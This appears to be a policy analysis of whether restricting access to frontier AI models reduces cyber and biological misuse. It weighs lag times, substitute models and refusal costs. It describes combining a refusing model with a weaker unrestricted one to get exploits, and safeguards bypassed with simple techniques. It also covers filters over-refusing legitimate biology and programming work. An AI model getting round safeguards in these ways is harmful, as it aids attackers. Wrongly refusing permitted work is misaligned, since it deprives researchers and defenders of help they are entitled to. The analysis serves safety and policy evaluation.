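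An attacker may also switch to a substitute before it is equally capable, because it costs less. AISI compared Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that both solved every time. It estimated from the developers' advertised prices that each task cost $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the cost of one with Opus. Attackers don't need to own powerful hardware either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion parameters, which is far too many for an ordinary laptop, but attackers can rent computers that will run it. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of their tests.

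A rival company's closed model can also partly substitute for a restricted one. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of AISI's hardest hacking tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6 percent. From then on, withholding Mythos Preview limited misuse of those skills only to the extent that OpenAI's filters stopped people from misusing GPT-5.5 in the same way. Anthropic may have kept a lead in building exploits for longer. In May, it reported that Mythos Preview could build full exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while other models managed almost none.

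### Combinations of weaker models

An attacker can also combine several models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that doesn't. The capable model never had to produce anything its developer would have wanted to block. Together, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded in writing deliberately insecure code 43 percent of the time, while neither exceeded 3 percent alone.

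The contractors who tested Fable 5.1 produced working exploits in a similar way, by combining Fable's permitted answers with a weaker model's work. Measuring how much Fable contributed requires running the same tasks with the weaker models alone and comparing the results.

Filters on a public model are more vulnerable to this problem than a gate that withholds the whole model. In April, someone without access to Mythos Preview could only combine models that were already public. Since June, everyone has been able to use Fable as the more capable model in such a pair, and the other model improves with each open-weight release.

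All the lag estimates above come from testing one model at a time, so they may overstate T. AISI or CAISI could pair the best public closed model, with its filters on, with the best open-weight model, and test which restricted tasks the pair can finish. An attacker has access to both, so the pair's score is the relevant one for judging a gate.

### What recorded misuse can and can't prove

Anthropic's September threat report covers malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and misuse of biology. The people behind them used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, an attempt at distillation, involved Fable or Mythos.

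That is what one would expect if the restrictions worked, but there are other explanations. Fable was on sale for only about 65 of the roughly 274 days the report covers, and Mythos had a few hundred member organizations at most. Anthropic would have found fewer cases involving such new models even without the gate and filters. The company also chose the cases because they were notable and says they "aren't typical misuse", so nobody can use them to calculate a rate.

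Many attackers didn't need a restricted model. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations and used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all the work of collecting over 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens from more than 40 companies' cloud systems in about 34 hours. Anthropic considers the help that AI gives at every stage of an attack a bigger risk than its ability to write exploits. If so, restricting the model that writes the best exploits leaves most current misuse unaffected, and M is smaller than the attention to Mythos would suggest.

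Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. Suppose criminals misused Fable 20 times and Anthropic had a 5 percent chance of catching each case. The chance of catching none would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, and Anthropic's report would then look the same as if the filters had worked perfectly. The true detection rate is unknown. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers used a victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview during the period the report covers isn't among the cases because it did nothing malicious that Anthropic knows of, and a spy who behaved as quietly might be missing too.

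Counting the distillation case as one incident also understates its significance. Fable's filters defeated Zhipu's attempt to copy its cybersecurity skills, but Zhipu then turned to other American models, so the filters may have displaced some of the harm rather than prevented it. Zhipu later published GLM-5.3, which anyone can use for hacking, so this one failed attempt could matter more than dozens of successful frauds. The record may be incomplete here too, since it omits the copying of Fable that the US agencies attribute to Moonshot.

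Reports from outside the company show attackers using models that no access control covers. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. In South Korea, an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. The House committees, citing public reports, say the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Criminals on Russian-language forums had been discussing GLM-5.2 since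 June (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

Supporters of gates could use this evidence to argue that attackers use cheap models because they can't get the best ones, and that their attacks would do more harm with Mythos. Critics could use the same evidence to argue that attackers are doing well without it. To decide between them, investigators would need to know how many attackers tried to get a restricted model, and how many failed attacks would have succeeded with one.

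### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic cites impressive results for Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, while SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) puts the total at more than 23,000. The two figures may cover different things, but neither source explains the gap. Mythos Preview rated over a quarter of the 23,000 as high-severity or critical. Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 of those and agreed with the model on 90.6 percent. If the checked flaws were typical, members had found at least 5,200 serious ones by May.

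OpenAI also has a total for fixes, but it is weak evidence about the effect of restricted access. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* reports that Codex Security had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of critical and high-severity flaws by mid-April. Codex Security, an agent that checks customers' code, predates GPT-5.4-Cyber, so those fixes can't be a result of giving vetted users the more permissive model. A useful figure for Trusted Access would be the number of serious flaws that members fixed with the restricted models and couldn't have fixed with the public ones.

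Glasswing needs the same comparison. Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had already found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the flaws without models like Mythos, and that the security company Aisle claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests. Anthropic also gave Glasswing members $100 million in credits. Skilled people probably found some of the 10,000 flaws because they had a large new budget to look for them, and they would have found some of the same flaws by spending that money on Opus.

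Giving a hospital's software supplier access to Mythos Preview helps the supplier find flaws whether or not anyone else has the model. Keeping the model from attackers gives the supplier time to fix those flaws. The restriction's benefit is therefore only what defenders could finish before attackers caught up.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported in April that 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. That was days after the announcement, so the figure can't show whether the program worked, but it does show how much fixing remained. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, cites a briefing that more than 250 security leaders helped to write. They considered it a bigger challenge to decide which flaws matter and fix them in time than to find them.

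The benefit of a restriction depends on how quickly flaws are repaired, as a made-up schedule shows. Suppose defenders find 2,000 flaws a month for the five months between Mythos Preview and an equally capable open-weight model. The software's maintainers take two months to issue each patch, and users take another month to install it. When the open-weight model arrives, users have patched only the flaws found in the first two months, or 4,000 out of 10,000. If users take three months to install patches, as a hospital with old equipment might, they have patched none. A company that halved its installation time could therefore gain as much as it would from a longer restriction.

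Publishing a patch also creates a risk, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Anthropic's threat report mentions criminals who do this on a large scale. Schappert argues that models like Mythos have cut the time available for installing a patch from days to hours. Where the patch hasn't been installed, a public flaw can be more dangerous than one nobody has noticed. The published totals for Glasswing and Codex Security count flaws in code, not machines with the fix installed, so they don't measure how much of this risk remains.

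Repairs that defenders finish during the lead last beyond it, and the formula leaves out this benefit. If the repairs prevent one incident a month for the following year, that adds 12 to the number the gate averts. A gate with a two-month lead averts 14 incidents while the lead lasts, so the repairs would prevent almost as many as the restriction itself.

### What wrong refusals cost

The restrictions have most clearly burdened biologists. Anthropic loosened Fable's biology filter in August, and blocks fell by 85 percent. If biologists asked the same kinds of questions before and after the change, the company had been diverting nearly seven requests for every one that it still thought worth diverting. IntuitionLabs noted in September that Anthropic's help pages still did not recommend Fable for professional biology or drug development.

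Programmers benefited much less. IntuitionLabs reports that fallbacks of every kind fell by roughly 67 percent on Claude's chat service, 17 percent in Claude Code and 7 percent for customers who call the model through Anthropic's developer platform. This is probably because programmers mostly set off the cybersecurity filter, which Anthropic had made stricter in July. The classifiers also scan connected files and search results, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block and leave a programmer with no obvious way to rephrase the question.

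The harm these blocks cause is hard to estimate. Most people who lose Fable for one question get a usable answer from Opus a moment later. A scientist whose project depends on the better model may lose weeks, but the published figures count sessions and requests, not delayed projects. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that the safeguards refused 94.2 percent of the hazardous prompts in its test, which is useful evidence about B. A matching test with ordinary questions from working virologists would measure part of D.

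Refusals can do more damage during an attack. When the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a breach of its systems, safeguards stopped American models from helping, so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The outcome was tolerable because a good open-weight model existed and Hugging Face's staff knew how to run it. A regional hospital might have neither the staff nor the time to do the same.

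The case also shows that D shrinks as substitutes improve. When GLM-5.3 became available to criminals, it also became available to excluded defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Once everyone can download a model with the restricted ability, the restriction no longer stops many attackers or deprives many defenders. It still creates paperwork and the risk that defenders will move permanently to models with weaker safeguards.

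The flaws that excluded organizations would have fixed are the hardest part of D to count, because nobody records them. The organizations that joined Glasswing in June had waited up to eight weeks longer than the first members, while those outside the program had to wait for Fable, whose filters block some of the work. If Anthropic had records of what the later members found in their first eight weeks, it could estimate how much the delay harmed them. Adding members also carries a risk, because each one gives attackers another place to steal access. Justin Beals, who runs the security startup Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that organizations with access "become high-value targets".

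### Cybersecurity, biology and general use

In cybersecurity, incidents are frequent enough to count, a restricted model's lead over models anyone can download is short, and defenders can use that time to remove the flaws that attackers need. A restriction there makes most sense as a brief head start, with early access for the people who maintain widely used software. The case for keeping it weakens every month after that. By December 2026, anyone could download a model with roughly the exploit-building ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April, so restricting Mythos Preview would now achieve little. Mythos 5.2 is more capable, and a developer should judge the restriction on it by its lead over GLM-5.3 rather than by the reasons given in April.

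A single biological attack could be far worse than any of the hacks described here. Suppose open access to a model created a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of an attack that killed 10,000 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a month, so a gate that blocks 70 percent of the risk for six months averts 42 expected deaths. The arithmetic is the same as in the first example, but the record of attacks is much less informative. Even without the gate, there would be a more than 99 percent chance of no attack in six months, so a clean record is almost no evidence about the risk. A developer has to rely instead on tests of how much the model helps someone who wants to cause harm.

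Protecting people with vaccines and drugs takes much longer than updating software, so defenders can prepare less during a six-month lead, and the benefit comes almost entirely from delaying attacks. Somebody who wants to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. These requirements lower M and give the police other chances to intervene.

The estimates of T are also much weaker in biology. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, and the lag in virology may differ from the general lag of six to eight months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do, so an open-weight model that reached the dangerous level would probably have weak safeguards, and nobody could withdraw it. If a developer is unsure whether the lead is three months or three years, the size of the possible harm is a good reason to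 keep the restriction, provided that real biologists can get access.

The case for gating general abilities such as programming and writing is the weakest of the three, although the lag is at least as long. If a model has five million users, one in 10,000 is an attacker, and withholding the model from the public stops 70 percent of attackers, then withholding it stops 350 attackers. About 14,000 honest users lose the model for each attacker stopped. Most of those attackers would continue with a slightly older model, as the groups in Anthropic's report did with Opus and Sonnet. Anthropic's withdrawal of all of Mythos Preview's abilities from the public was tolerable for two months partly because good alternatives existed for ordinary work.

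### Separating the gate from filters and monitoring

Even a reliable fall in misuse wouldn't show which safeguard caused it. Mythos members pass an identity check, face looser filters and agree to let Anthropic keep their data, while Fable users skip the application and face stricter filters. If members misuse the model less, the reason could be the vetting, the monitoring, or Anthropic's choice to invite respectable companies.

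Anthropic changed its filters at different times in different subjects, which offers one way to isolate their effect. It tightened the cybersecurity filter in July and loosened the biology filter in August. If hacking attempts fell after July while suspicious biology requests held steady, the tighter cybersecurity filter would be the most likely cause, since both subjects had the same customers and monitoring. Anthropic has also published a list of the cyber harms that Fable's classifiers are designed to prevent and those they aren't. Misuse in the second group would serve as a comparison. Anthropic would have to count attempts as well as successes, and correct for the growing number of users.

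A developer could estimate the effect of vetting by comparing applicants just above and just below a requirement. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires smaller security firms to have a business registration at least one year old. A firm registered 13 months ago is probably much like one registered 11 months ago, but only the older firm is eligible. If the older firms find and fix many more serious flaws, the difference is a fair estimate of how much of this work the rule prevents. The method is less suited to measuring misuse, which is probably too rare among a few dozen firms to compare.

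A developer can also estimate how much misuse its monitoring misses. Suppose automated classifiers identify 40 abusive accounts, and investigators who haven't seen the classifiers' results identify 30 from victims' reports, with 12 accounts on both lists. The classifiers caught 12 of the investigators' 30, or 40 percent. If they also caught 40 percent of all abusive accounts, the total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100, and 42 are on neither list. Biologists use much the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to catch the same careless criminals, so developers should also have people review a random sample of unflagged traffic.

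None of this would show what attackers do after a developer turns them away. Finding out would require companies that investigate break-ins to record which model the attacker used, whether they reached it through an open-weight copy, a stolen account or a resold account, and whether they had tried something else first. Developers could supply the dates when they rejected or banned the same people. A government institute such as AISI could match the two sets of records without publishing any customer's name, then report how many attackers gave up, how many switched to another model, and how much longer their next attack took.
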